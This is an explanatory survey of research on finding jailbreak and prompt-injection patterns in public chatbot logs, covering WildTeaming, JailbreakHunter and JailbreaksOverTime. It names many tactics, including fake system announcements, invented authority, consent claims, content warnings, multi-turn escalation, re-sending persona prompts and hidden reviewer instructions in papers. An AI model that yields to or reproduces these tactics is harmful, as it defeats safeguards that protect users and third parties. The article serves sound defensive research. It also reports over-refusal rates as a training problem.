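# Finding New Jailbreak and Manipulation Patterns in Real User Conversations with Language Models

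## What chat logs record and how attacks show up in them

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Their developers also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. Some users try to persuade the models to break these safety rules, and some outsiders plant hostile instructions in web pages and files that a model is likely to read. Both kinds of attack leave traces in chat logs, the stored records of conversations with a model. Researchers and developers search these logs to learn which techniques people use for their own ends, rather than as hired testers, and to notice new ones early.

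### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and manipulation

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce what its safety rules prohibit. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a malicious prompt into the payload, which is the forbidden request, and the exploit, which is the surrounding text meant to make the model comply. An exploit that works with many different payloads is a universal jailbreak. Its author can post it online with a blank where the request goes, and anyone can fill in the blank. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in real use are universal, because an exploit that works for only one request takes more effort and others can't reuse it.

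An exploit's tactics are the devices it uses, such as a fictional frame, a claim of authority, or an odd output format. One prompt often combines several. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 prompts from a public jailbreak site into ten patterns, many of them overlapping, and found some form of pretending in 97% of the prompts.

Prompt injection is an attempt to divert a model from its assigned task by placing instructions in text it processes. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a web page, a file or an email. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) mentions real research papers that contained a hidden line telling any AI reviewer to write a positive review.

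To illustrate these terms, suppose a bookshop assistant's safety rules forbid it to reveal how novels end. The question "Who is the murderer?" is the payload, and the assistant refuses to answer it when it is asked on its own. A customer who asks the assistant to play a retired critic, and then asks the critic the question, is attempting a jailbreak with role play as the tactic. If the same role play gets the assistant to reveal the ending of every book in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak. Another customer asks about new releases, and the assistant consults a publisher's web page where someone has hidden an instruction to recommend only that publisher's books. This is indirect prompt injection, and the customer had no part in it. A third customer claims to be the author's editor, complains that the assistant is being obstructive, asks only who survives chapter ten, and then asks about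 later chapters over an afternoon. This is manipulation, which means steering a model by false pretexts, pressure or gradual escalation, often over several turns or sessions. If the supposed editor gets the ending, the whole series of messages is also a jailbreak.

Here "manipulation" means users steering models, though in writing about AI it also commonly means a model influencing its users.

Other writers define these terms differently. Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, says it attacks an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted instructions, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model (reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). A Cisco post on an attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, also counts hostile input that an attacker types straight into the model as "direct" prompt injection.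 The choice of definition can greatly change how many jailbreaks a study counts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) defines jailbreaking as any conversation that produces harmful content, whatever the user intended. By that definition, a person who asks bluntly and gets a harmful answer has jailbroken the model, even though the log contains no exploit.

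### What a log holds

A chat log contains at least the user's messages and the model's replies, in order. Most logs also include a few facts about the exchange, which determine what questions a researcher can use them to answer. The records of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from 2023, contain an identifier, the model's name, the text, the detected language and the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that scores text for categories such as hate or violence. The records have no timestamps, so Creo and colleagues excluded them when looking for trends over time.

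WildChat, the other large public collection, does record times. It also gives the user's country and state and a hashed IP address, a scrambled form of the network address that lets researchers link conversations without seeing the address. The link is weak because one person may use several networks and many people may share one. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, removed 3,099 hashed addresses and 677,000 conversations from WildChat because the addresses probably belonged to shared networks. They also studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where the company could recognise users by account logins and cookies. Finding manipulation across sessions requires that sort of identification, since each session may look harmless on its own.

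When a model works as an agent, fetching pages and running tools for the user, a full log also contains the text it fetched, which is where indirect prompt injections appear. A log of only messages and replies may show the model abruptly doing something the user didn't ask for, without showing the cause.

### Three sources of evidence

The fullest logs are a provider's own traffic, which is current, covers every kind of use, and comes with account data. Outsiders almost never see these logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that user conversations are private and that developers usually cannot share them, even with safety organisations. Anyone can use public research collections to check a finding, but these are older and come from unusual groups of users. The remaining source is prompts posted on forums.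 Researchers have identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026). A posted prompt is evidence of what people recommend to each other, but not of how many people tried it or with what payload.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 models, collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023 on a free website that required no registration. Visitors could talk to a single model, by default the open model Vicuna, or use Chatbot Arena, where two models answer the same prompt side by side. Nearly half the conversations (490,712) are with one version of Vicuna, and only 7,304 are with GPT-4. Many visitors came to try the models out, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the sessions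 as evaluations that front-load adversarial and explicit prompts. The collection therefore contains many attacks, but it is a poor guide to how common they are elsewhere.

WildChat began as a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to people who agreed twice to publication, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts. The public version of its successor, WildChat-4.8M, has 3,199,860 conversations from April 9, 2023 to August 1, 2025, with models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, according to Potts and Sudhof's *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026). The name refers to a larger total, from which the makers removed 1.54 million toxic conversations to create the public version, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports.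 A search for successful jailbreaks would naturally start with those removed conversations, about a third of the total, but people who download the public version don't get them.

Ai2, which hosts WildChat, warns that the service mainly attracted developers and other IT workers. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's most active users, with far more conversations about programming and creative writing and fewer about shopping and travel. Potts and Sudhof estimate that more than 200,000 transcripts come from a single automated agent, which somebody seems to have run on the free service to answer a gaming group's chat.

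A newer kind of public collection contains conversations that users chose to publish. *ShareChat* (2025) has 142,808 conversations from five platforms, including Claude, Gemini and Grok. This widens the range of models covered, but people presumably share the conversations that pleased or amused them.

Sheahan and Carroll tested how well a public collection can stand in for a provider's traffic. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the rates of bad replies in 19 categories with the rates in ChatGPT's real traffic. For the three newest models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is fairly good for conversations two or three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents than in the others, and they note that WildChat has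 few long tasks or tool-using conversations. Because the test measured what models do wrong rather than how users attack them, it gives only indirect support to WildChat as a record of attacks, and no support to it as a record of indirect prompt injection.

### From raw traffic to a confirmed attack

The projects that search these logs differ in scale and purpose, but they all filter the traffic, group or label what remains, test whether a suspected attack works, and then act on the result.

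Filtering is unavoidable because nobody can read a million conversations, but no later step can recover a conversation that the filter discards. The usual filter is a moderation classifier, which detects harmful content rather than attacks. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over LMSYS-Chat-1M, and it flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5%, including 33,968 for sexual content. The other categories they report are harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. A calmly worded request for help with a scam fits none of these five categories, so an attack that contains such a request may go unflagged.

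The tool also missed harmful text within its own categories. Zheng and colleagues built a test of 110 messages, most of them toxic, that an earlier version of the tool had let through. The next version scored 0.36, where 1 means every label is right, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. The messages were chosen to be hard to classify, so the scores do not describe ordinary traffic, but new attacks are likely to be hard to classify too. One remedy is to keep a conversation if either the user's prompt or the model's reply is flagged. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) does this because the moderation tool sometimes overlooks subtle requests.

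Simpler choices can lose just as much. Some projects keep only conversations with a single user message, which excludes gradual manipulation. When Zheng and colleagues sorted their users' prompts by topic, they dropped those longer than 1,536 characters. That cutoff is reasonable for a survey of topics, but it would remove the longest role-play templates from a search for jailbreaks.

To group conversations, researchers label them by hand, ask a language model to label them, or use a program to cluster them by similarity. Zheng and colleagues clustered prompts from 100,000 English conversations. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, divided the prompts into 20 clusters, and had GPT-4 summarise the typical members of each. Three clusters held unsafe topics. Two others contained many near-copies of the same template, which probably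 came from scripts. This kind of clustering finds frequent patterns, so a technique that only three people have tried will usually end up inside a larger cluster.

A suspicious prompt in a log may never have worked, or the model may have answered because its safety training did not cover the payload, in which case the elaborate story around it had no effect. The standard way to tell is to test the prompt with other payloads. Liu and colleagues combined each of their 78 prompts with 40 forbidden questions and ran every combination five times on each of two models, since a model's answers vary between runs. They judged the answers to all 31,200 queries by hand. Piet and colleagues automate the same idea.

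An attack's success rate applies only to the model tested. Zheng and colleagues replayed 50 jailbreak conversations from their logs against several models and measured the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed). The rate ranged from 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat to 74% for Alpaca-13B, an open model without safety training. GPT-4's rate was 34%.

After confirming an attack, a provider can block similar prompts, add examples to the model's safety training, tighten the rules or suspend an account. Blocking requires a detector, and two rates measure its accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of real attacks that it flags. The attacks it misses are called false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every input catches every attack but also flags every harmless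 input.

The false positive rate also matters, even when it is small, because attacks are rare. Piet and colleagues report a detector with a true positive rate of 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 1,000 of a million conversations were attacks, it would catch 997 of them and flag 999 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, so about half of its alarms would be false. At a false positive rate of 1%, there would be about ten false alarms for every real one. That may be tolerable for a person reviewing a queue of suspicious conversations, but probably not for a filter that refuses to answer paying customers.

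### Why attacks change

A developer's update can make a working jailbreak useless. Creo and colleagues followed WildChat month by month and found that the replies became less toxic in June 2023 and largely stayed that way, which they attribute to new model versions. The toxicity of users' messages barely changed. Most likely, people kept asking for much the same things but succeeded less often, and some probably then looked for other ways to ask. Liu and colleagues say that OpenAI's stricter rules against known jailbreak prompts could not end jailbreaking because language offers so many ways to make the same request.

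Attacks also change because users copy one another. Piet and colleagues describe a process of discovery and diffusion, in which someone finds a prompt that works and posts it, and many others adopt it. WildChat contains a harmless example, a template for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney that went viral in 2023, probably from a GitHub page. Potts and Sudhof found variants of it in 4,335 of the 26,958 conversations they sampled, about 16%, but it had almost disappeared after September 2024. A successful jailbreak will probably also produce many near-identical texts, but only a few exist at the start, when a warning would be most useful. Cleaning the data can remove these copies altogether. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* removed repetitive conversations to get more variety, and kept fewer than 250,000 of about a million English conversations.

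The mix of users also shifts. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months, and that most of the change in traffic came from new users who behaved differently from the start. They did not study jailbreaks, but if the same holds for attackers, a rise in some tactic may come from new attackers rather than from existing ones changing their methods.

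Developers cannot retrain a large model every time a new jailbreak prompt circulates. Piet and colleagues note that retraining is slow and expensive, and that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate detector is much cheaper to update. It needs updates because the prompts it receives change over time, which is called drift, and a detector trained on older jailbreaks can become less accurate on newer ones.

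## WildTeaming and JailbreakHunter: finding jailbreak tactics in public chat logs

Developers need examples of current jailbreaks to update detectors or retrain models. In 2024, two research teams searched for them in the public chat collections LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, describes WildTeaming, an automated pipeline that splits users' jailbreak prompts into tactics and recombines the tactics into new attacks. *JailbreakHunter*, by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), presents an interactive program that helps a person search the same logs by eye. WildTeaming covers far more prompts, but only from conversations with a single user message. Analysts can use JailbreakHunter to follow a user through a long conversation, but their reading speed limits how much they can cover.

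### How WildTeaming extracts tactics

Jiang and colleagues started with the single-turn conversations (one user message and one reply) in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept those in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either message. To remove blunt requests with no jailbreak in them, they sent each remaining prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small open model with only light safety training, and kept the prompt if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answer harmful. They appear to have reasoned that even light training teaches a model to refuse blunt requests, so a prompt that still gets a harmful answer probably contains a jailbreak. This left 16,854 prompts, 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat.

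The filter makes mistakes in both directions, and other results in the paper give a rough idea of how many. A model of the same size that the researchers trained on the original Tulu2 data gave harmful answers to 20.8% of the plain requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, so a fair number of blunt requests probably passed the filter. The same model gave harmful answers to only 49.7% of a set of "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which are jailbreaks that users had posted online. If the rate was similar in the logs, the filter removed about half of such jailbreaks because they failed on Tulu2, including some that had worked on the model the user was talking to.

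The researchers then read about 200 of the remaining prompts and defined 35 tactics. Some were already well known, such as asking the model to play an evil chatbot or ordering it to ignore earlier instructions. Others change the form of the request, for instance by asking for a play script or a data table, or surround it with irrelevant style instructions. A few are hardly tactics, such as asking politely or simply making an unusual harmful request, which suggests that some blunt requests got through the filter.

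GPT-4 labelled the full set. For each prompt, it first wrote the plain request, then listed the tactics the user had added to it. It could choose from the 35 definitions or add its own, and it had to quote the relevant passage and give a reason for each tactic. Suppose a customer tells the bookshop assistant that he is the novel's proofreader, that the author has approved his question, and that the answer should be a stage dialogue. The plain request is still "Who is the murderer?", and the tactics are a professional pretext, a claim of consent and a change of format. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances of tactics, about six per prompt.

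Many of these described the same tactic in different words. To merge them, Jiang and colleagues converted each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped the definitions into 5,688 clusters using a similarity threshold of 0.75. They compared definitions rather than names because GPT-4 sometimes gave very different names to the same idea.

Some of the paper's example clusters isolate a single tactic better than others. One contains seven ways of saying that the user places the request in a fictional scene, which is what the method should produce. Another, about role play as a rule-breaking character, also contains threats against the model's existence, which most people would call a separate tactic. The figure of 5,688 is a count of groups of similar definitions, and it would change with the similarity threshold.

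### Which tactics were new

Jiang and colleagues describe tactics that they say nobody had systematically documented, including putting a content warning before the harmful text, blaming the model in advance for not complying, and presenting the harm as humour. GPT-4 also identified fake system announcements, invented ranks that make the user the model's superior, claims that the request is part of the user's job, and claims that everyone affected has consented. Several of these are ordinary ways of manipulating people. Chat logs are worth searching because an engineer who attacks a model by adjusting formats and character strings might never think of such tactics.

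The collection leans heavily towards sexual content, as the moderation tool's flags did in LMSYS-Chat-1M. One of the 35 seed tactics is role play as a sexual character, and assigning sexual characters is also one of the large clusters that smaller tactics most often occur with. The tactics probably represent users seeking erotic fiction better than those seeking help with fraud or malware. The paper acknowledges that its sources may not show everything real users do.

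### Are the logs really more diverse?

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* claims that the logs contain more distinct tactics than any other source it examined. Its researchers ran the same GPT-4 labelling on nine other sets of prompts, and none produced more than 510 clusters. But those sets had between 5 and 1,400 prompts each, compared with 16,854 from the logs. The table below shows the counts and two figures calculated from them.

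| Source | Prompts | Clusters | Clusters per prompt | Minimum expected from as many log prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs (both collections) | 16,854 | 5,688 | 0.34 | – |
| DAN (posted jailbreaks) | 666 | 510 | 0.77 | 225 |
| TrustLLM (jailbreak templates) | 1,400 | 280 | 0.20 | 472 |
| DecodingTrust (jailbreak templates) | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 2 |
| PAIR (automated attacks) | 400 | 162 | 0.41 | 135 |
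| TAP (automated attacks) | 398 | 149 | 0.37 | 134 |
| PAP (automated attacks) | 398 | 118 | 0.30 | 134 |
| HH-RLHF (safety training) | 500 | 66 | 0.13 | 169 |
| Safety Llamas (safety training) | 500 | 66 | 0.13 | 169 |
| Safe-RLHF (safety training) | 500 | 84 | 0.17 | 169 |

The logs contain fewer different tactics per prompt than the DAN templates or the attacks from PAIR, a program that writes jailbreaks automatically, but this ratio is biased against large samples. Each tactic counts only the first time it appears, so later prompts add fewer new ones. If a source has 100 equally common tactics and each prompt uses one, a sample of 100 prompts would contain about 63 different tactics, a ratio of 0.63. A sample of 1,000 prompts from the same source would contain nearly all 100, a ratio of about 0.10. DecodingTrust has a ratio of 1 because it has only five prompts.

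A fair comparison would use samples of equal size. It would draw 666 log prompts at random, count their clusters, repeat this many times, and compare the average with the 510 clusters in the DAN templates. Ecologists call this rarefaction and use it to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. The expected number of clusters can also be calculated without repeated draws. If a cluster appears in k of the 16,854 log prompts, its chance of appearing in a random sample of 666 is about 1 − (1 − 666/16,854)^k. That is 4% for a cluster found in one prompt and 33% for a cluster found in ten. Adding these chances for all clusters gives the expected number. This requires the frequency of every cluster, but the paper charts only the top 20.

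The published totals are still enough to calculate a minimum number of clusters for a smaller random sample. If one adds log prompts in random order, each prompt adds fewer new clusters on average than the one before, so a smaller sample must average at least as many clusters per prompt as the whole set. A random sample of 666 prompts would have at least 225 clusters on average, provided that the cluster boundaries stay the same.

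By this test, the logs are more diverse than the TrustLLM templates, the PAP attacks and all three safety-training sets, even at equal size. The test doesn't settle how the logs compare with DAN, PAIR and TAP, because the minimum for the logs is lower than the figures for those sets, but the true figure could be well above that minimum. An equal-sample test against DAN would also have to account for duplicates, since a log may contain the same template many times, while the DAN prompts are a collection of posted templates.

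The two collections also overlap surprisingly little. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 2,526 clusters and WildChat has 3,903, but the combined total is 5,688, so only about 740 clusters seem to occur in both. This is probably partly because users have a very large number of rare tactics, and partly because GPT-4 described the same tactics in enough different ways to produce many small clusters. We can't tell from the published counts how much each contributes.

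### Turning tactics back into attacks

The second half of WildTeaming produces new jailbreaks for red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. It takes a plain harmful request and some tactics from the collection, and prompts a language model, Mixtral-8×7B, to rewrite the request using them. In the main experiments, it drew three tactics at random and always added a fourth that specifies how the reply should begin. Mixtral sometimes disguises a request so heavily that it becomes a different request or a harmless one, so two classifiers discard such drafts. On Vicuna-7B, this screening reduced the average number of attempts before a success from 3.64 to 2.46.

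Jiang and colleagues compared WildTeaming with PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt based on the target's reply and tries again. On 159 requests from HarmBench, the two methods were about equally good at finding one successful attack. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of requests and PAIR on 78.6%. Against Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming succeeded on 93.1% and PAIR on 94.3%.

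WildTeaming did better than PAIR at finding several different attacks on the same request. The researchers gave each method 30 attempts and measured the share of requests for which it found at least one distinct successful attack, at least two, and so on up to five. They then averaged the five shares. WildTeaming scored 60.1% against GPT-4 and 88.1% against Vicuna-7B, while PAIR scored 44.9% and 59.5%. The gap was much smaller against GPT-3.5, where WildTeaming scored 65.8% and PAIR 61.2%.

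Variety matters to developers because a fix for one successful attack may leave others working. But the experiment does not show that the variety came from using the logs. WildTeaming draws new tactics for each attempt, while PAIR keeps revising earlier prompts, so WildTeaming's attacks would probably be more varied wherever the tactics came from. A better test would give the same rewriting model some tactics from the logs and some from another source, such as a list invented by a model.

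### Training on WildJailbreak

Jiang and colleagues also used the pipeline to make WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with suitable replies for safety training. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests and 50,050 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as questions with alarming keywords. WildTeaming then disguised requests of both kinds with tactics from the logs, which gave 82,728 harmful and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The harmless prompts are included to prevent over-refusal. Without them, a model could learn to refuse any request that contains role play or an elaborate pretext, even if the request is acceptable.

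To test WildJailbreak, the researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on general instruction data, with the refusals removed, and different parts of the dataset. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers and, in the last column, the share of harmless disguised prompts that the model refused.

| Training data | Plain harmful requests | DAN jailbreaks | WildJailbreak's harmful test prompts | Refusals of harmless disguised prompts |
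|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data without refusals | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Original Tulu2 data, with refusals | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 1.6% |
| General data plus older public safety sets | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| General data plus all four parts of WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| General data plus harmful parts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| General data plus plain parts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
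| General data plus disguised parts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The full set made the model much safer with almost no increase in over-refusal. Training on harmful prompts alone gave the best result on disguised attacks, but the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked similar. Refusals on XSTest, a common over-refusal test that uses plain questions, rose only from 8.8% with the full set to 10.0%, so that test would hardly have revealed the problem. The model needed both the plain and the disguised parts of the set, because the plain parts did little against jailbreaks and the disguised parts were less effective than the plain ones against direct requests.

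The 1.7% figure is too optimistic an estimate of protection against real users, because the test prompts came from the same pipeline as the training prompts and have much the same style. On the DAN jailbreaks, which people wrote, the rate was 14.0%, which is still a large improvement on 66.0% and probably the better guide to how the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Jiang and colleagues say that their synthetic prompts do not fully resemble what users write.

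The model's general ability changed little. Its score fell from 75.9 to 74.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and rose from 5.84 to 6.29 on MT-Bench, another such test. Even 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak made a clear difference, but the researchers needed up to 60,000 to get above 95% on a combined measure of refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

A shorter workshop version of *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports results for 25 existing models on the 2,000 disguised harmful test prompts. Attack success rates ranged from 14.8% for Llama-3-8B to 76.2% for Mistral-7B, and four versions of GPT-4 were between 29.4% and 38.6%. Newer versions were not always safer. The rates for three successive versions of GPT-3.5 were 46.8%, 43.9% and 61.2%, which suggests that developers should repeat such tests after every update.

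Researchers still use the tactics in WildJailbreak. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied 912 of its strategies to each of 125 harmful requests, making 114,000 test prompts. They sorted these into 14 categories of cyberattack because WildJailbreak has no such labels. The tactics come from prompts that users wrote no later than spring 2024, mostly to models that are now old. The test set can therefore show whether old tactics still work, but it can't include any that users have invented since.

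### Searching by eye with JailbreakHunter

Jin and colleagues point out that people who have a working jailbreak often keep it private, so collections of posted jailbreaks are incomplete. The private prompts still end up in chat logs, among a huge number of others. *WildChat* (2024) reports that at least one of two classifiers marked 10.46% of user turns and 6.58% of chatbot turns in its collection as toxic, so even the suspicious part is too large to read through. JailbreakHunter is meant to help an analyst decide which conversations to read.

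The analyst first filters the conversations, for instance by model, language, type of harm or number of turns. The program combines all the user's messages in each remaining conversation, computes an embedding, and draws the conversations as points on a map, with similar ones close together. It adds the 666 DAN prompts to the same map for reference. The program counts a conversation as a successful attack if the moderation tool flagged any of the model's replies, and colours the points accordingly. Like the definition that Creo and colleagues use, this rule also counts blunt requests that the model granted. The analyst can select a region of the map to see its success rate and most frequent words.

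When the analyst opens a conversation, the program lists its turns in order. Each line shows whether the moderation tool flagged the message or the reply, and how similar the message is to the closest DAN prompt. The analyst can then compare a single turn with the five most similar DAN prompts, with shared words or passages highlighted. A long shared passage usually means the user copied a known jailbreak. If the overlap is small but the replies are harmful, the analyst may have found a new one.

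In the first of two case studies, an experienced safety researcher looked at 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. On the map, the researcher noticed a group some distance from the DAN prompts, in which 25 of 28 conversations had flagged replies. In one of these, the user's second message asked for a content warning and described a fictional sexual setting. The user then gave further instructions over several turns. The moderation tool flagged the model's replies from the sixth turn onwards, but did not flag the user's sixth message.

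None of the DAN prompts used this approach, but the researcher found through a web search that the LMSYS-Chat-1M paper had already documented it. WildTeaming's list of new tactics also includes the content warning. A tactic can easily look new when the list used for comparison is incomplete, so checking whether anyone has described it before requires a separate search.

In the second study, a jailbreak specialist looked for users who had succeeded after a refusal. The specialist filtered WildChat for conversations in which the first reply was short, unflagged and contained a word typical of refusals, such as "sorry", and a later reply was flagged. This left 503 conversations. In one of them, GPT-3.5 declined a request to take on a sexual persona but complied when the user sent the same prompt again. It later refused two more requests, then complied after the user sent the persona prompt a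 third time. In another conversation, the user responded to refusals with short reminders to stay in character.

Jin and colleagues had nine researchers try JailbreakHunter, and all nine found jailbreak prompts with it. Eight agreed that it made the task easy, and eight were keen to use it in future. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of spotting suspicious conversations on the map highest, at 6.33, and the ease of understanding what a group of conversations had in common lowest, at 4.89. The program scored 68.70 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Two researchers worried that beginners would find it hard to learn.

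This is evidence that specialists like the program, but the evaluation did not measure how many jailbreaks they missed or how much time they saved compared with an ordinary search. Two of the nine specialists had also helped define the program's requirements. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that subtle jailbreaks can get past the moderation tools their filters rely on, and that the program may struggle with more than ten million data points.

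### Why single-turn mining misses gradual manipulation

WildTeaming would have discarded the conversation with the content warning at the first step because it has more than one user message. Splitting it into separate messages would not have helped much. The sixth message looked harmless to the moderation tool, and Tulu2, given that message alone, would have had no scene to continue and would probably have written something harmless. The second message might have passed the filter, but it is only the start of the attack. The persona prompt in the other case study is easier to extract, but single-turn mining would miss that it failed at first and that repeating it was enough to make it work.

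For this reason, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector has to consider the whole dialogue. It describes an attack called Crescendo, in which the attacker asks a series of questions that each look harmless and reaches the harmful content only after building up enough context. It also mentions a set of 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks with tactics that automated single-turn attacks did not reproduce.

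Experiments confirm that spreading a request over several turns can work. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, extending a conversation to six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8% for the kinds of request that had succeeded least often in a single message. Such experiments measure how vulnerable models are to this approach, but not how often ordinary users try it.

*Speak Easy* (2025) cites a real conversation from public logs in which a user starts with a general question about drugs and moves in small steps towards a request connected with suicide. This resembles a gradual attack, but the user may equally have been in distress and not trying to manipulate the model. Researchers often can't tell which from the text alone, so a study that counts every such conversation as manipulation will count too many.

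The same uncertainty affects the training of detectors. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a training set of 98,626 conversations, each labeled as a whole, of which 49% are jailbreaks. About half of the jailbreaks frame a harmful request as legitimate, and another 9,839 are short conversations that escalate from turn to turn. Some of the safe examples come from WildChat, where JailbreakHunter's users found multi-turn jailbreaks. The safe examples therefore need careful checking, because any jailbreak left among them would teach the detector to let similar ones through.

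### Attempts that continue in a new conversation

A user whose prompt fails may also open a new chat, change a sentence and try again. The log then contains two separate conversations, each with a single user message. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to connect such attempts. The paper is about how people write stories with ChatGPT and mostly doesn't discuss attacks, but the same method could probably follow a jailbreak through its revisions.

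Researchers identified 275,635 story prompts in WildChat-4.8M and split the beginning of each into overlapping sequences of three tokens (words or parts of words). They linked two prompts if at least half of the distinct sequences in the pair appeared in both. Within each group of linked prompts, they connected every prompt to the earlier one it most resembled. This produced 24,291 trees that show how a user kept revising the same idea, sometimes returning to an older version. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs of prompts by hand and agreed with the program on every one.

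In 94.2% of cases, the earlier version was in a different conversation. A tool that looks only within conversations would miss nearly all the revisions, at least for this kind of use. JailbreakHunter's map would place the versions near each other because their texts are similar, but it would not show their order or that one was a revision of another.

It is hard to say how many of these revisions were attempts to get around a refusal. Deshmukh and colleagues classed 43.5% of the story prompts as explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat overall, so many of the users were asking for material that a model might refuse. But using automated labeling, they counted about 67,000 edits to the plot and only about 17,600 to personas, role instructions and output formats, where most jailbreak wording would be expected. Even those edits often have innocent purposes, such as changing the style of a script.

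Very similar prompts often came from different hashed IP addresses. Deshmukh and colleagues thought the simplest explanation was one person using several networks, so they treated the addresses within a cluster as a single user. They acknowledge that people sometimes share prompts through forums or Discord groups, in which case their method would merge several people into one. This would be a serious problem for a study of jailbreaks, because a template spreading among many users could look like the work of one persistent person.

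## JailbreaksOverTime: how detectors age and how they can be updated

Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to measure how well a jailbreak detector works in the months after it is trained, which WildTeaming can't show because it pools prompts from many months. They put jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023 in date order, trained a detector on the first month, and tracked its accuracy through the rest of the year. They also tested two ways of keeping up with new attacks. One retrains the detector every week on labels it assigned itself, and the other detects jailbreaks by their effects on a model.

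Most of the attacks in the dataset come from forums, because few chat logs contain jailbreaks that are both dated and labelled. The results therefore depend partly on how people shared jailbreaks in 2023.

### How jailbreaks spread on forums

JailbreakChat was a website where people posted universal jailbreaks. The site listed each prompt after a brief check. Users could vote it up or down and change their vote later, for instance if the prompt stopped working. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, and old copies of its pages in the Internet Archive show how each prompt's popularity rose and fell.

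Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a larger collection, JailbreakHub, for *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, about 9%, mainly by using the posters' own tags.

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 over 250 days, adapting them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

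Shen and colleagues counted the characters that would have to change to turn one prompt into another, and grouped prompts that were similar enough. This gave the 131 "jailbreak communities" mentioned earlier, which are families of similar prompts, not groups of people. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger families involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average.

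Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-sharing websites about 23 days later. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other not to post it publicly, where it might be noticed. From September 2023, more than 75% of new jailbreaks came from the websites. A developer who watched only Reddit would have learned of some attacks months late and missed many of the later ones posted on the websites.

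Shen and colleagues also tested 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest families on 390 forbidden questions. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 68.5%, but the model answered 41.0% of the same questions without a jailbreak. For example, it readily answered questions about political lobbying and legal matters, which OpenAI's rules restricted at the time. The jailbreaks made a much bigger difference for questions about illegal activity, raising the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

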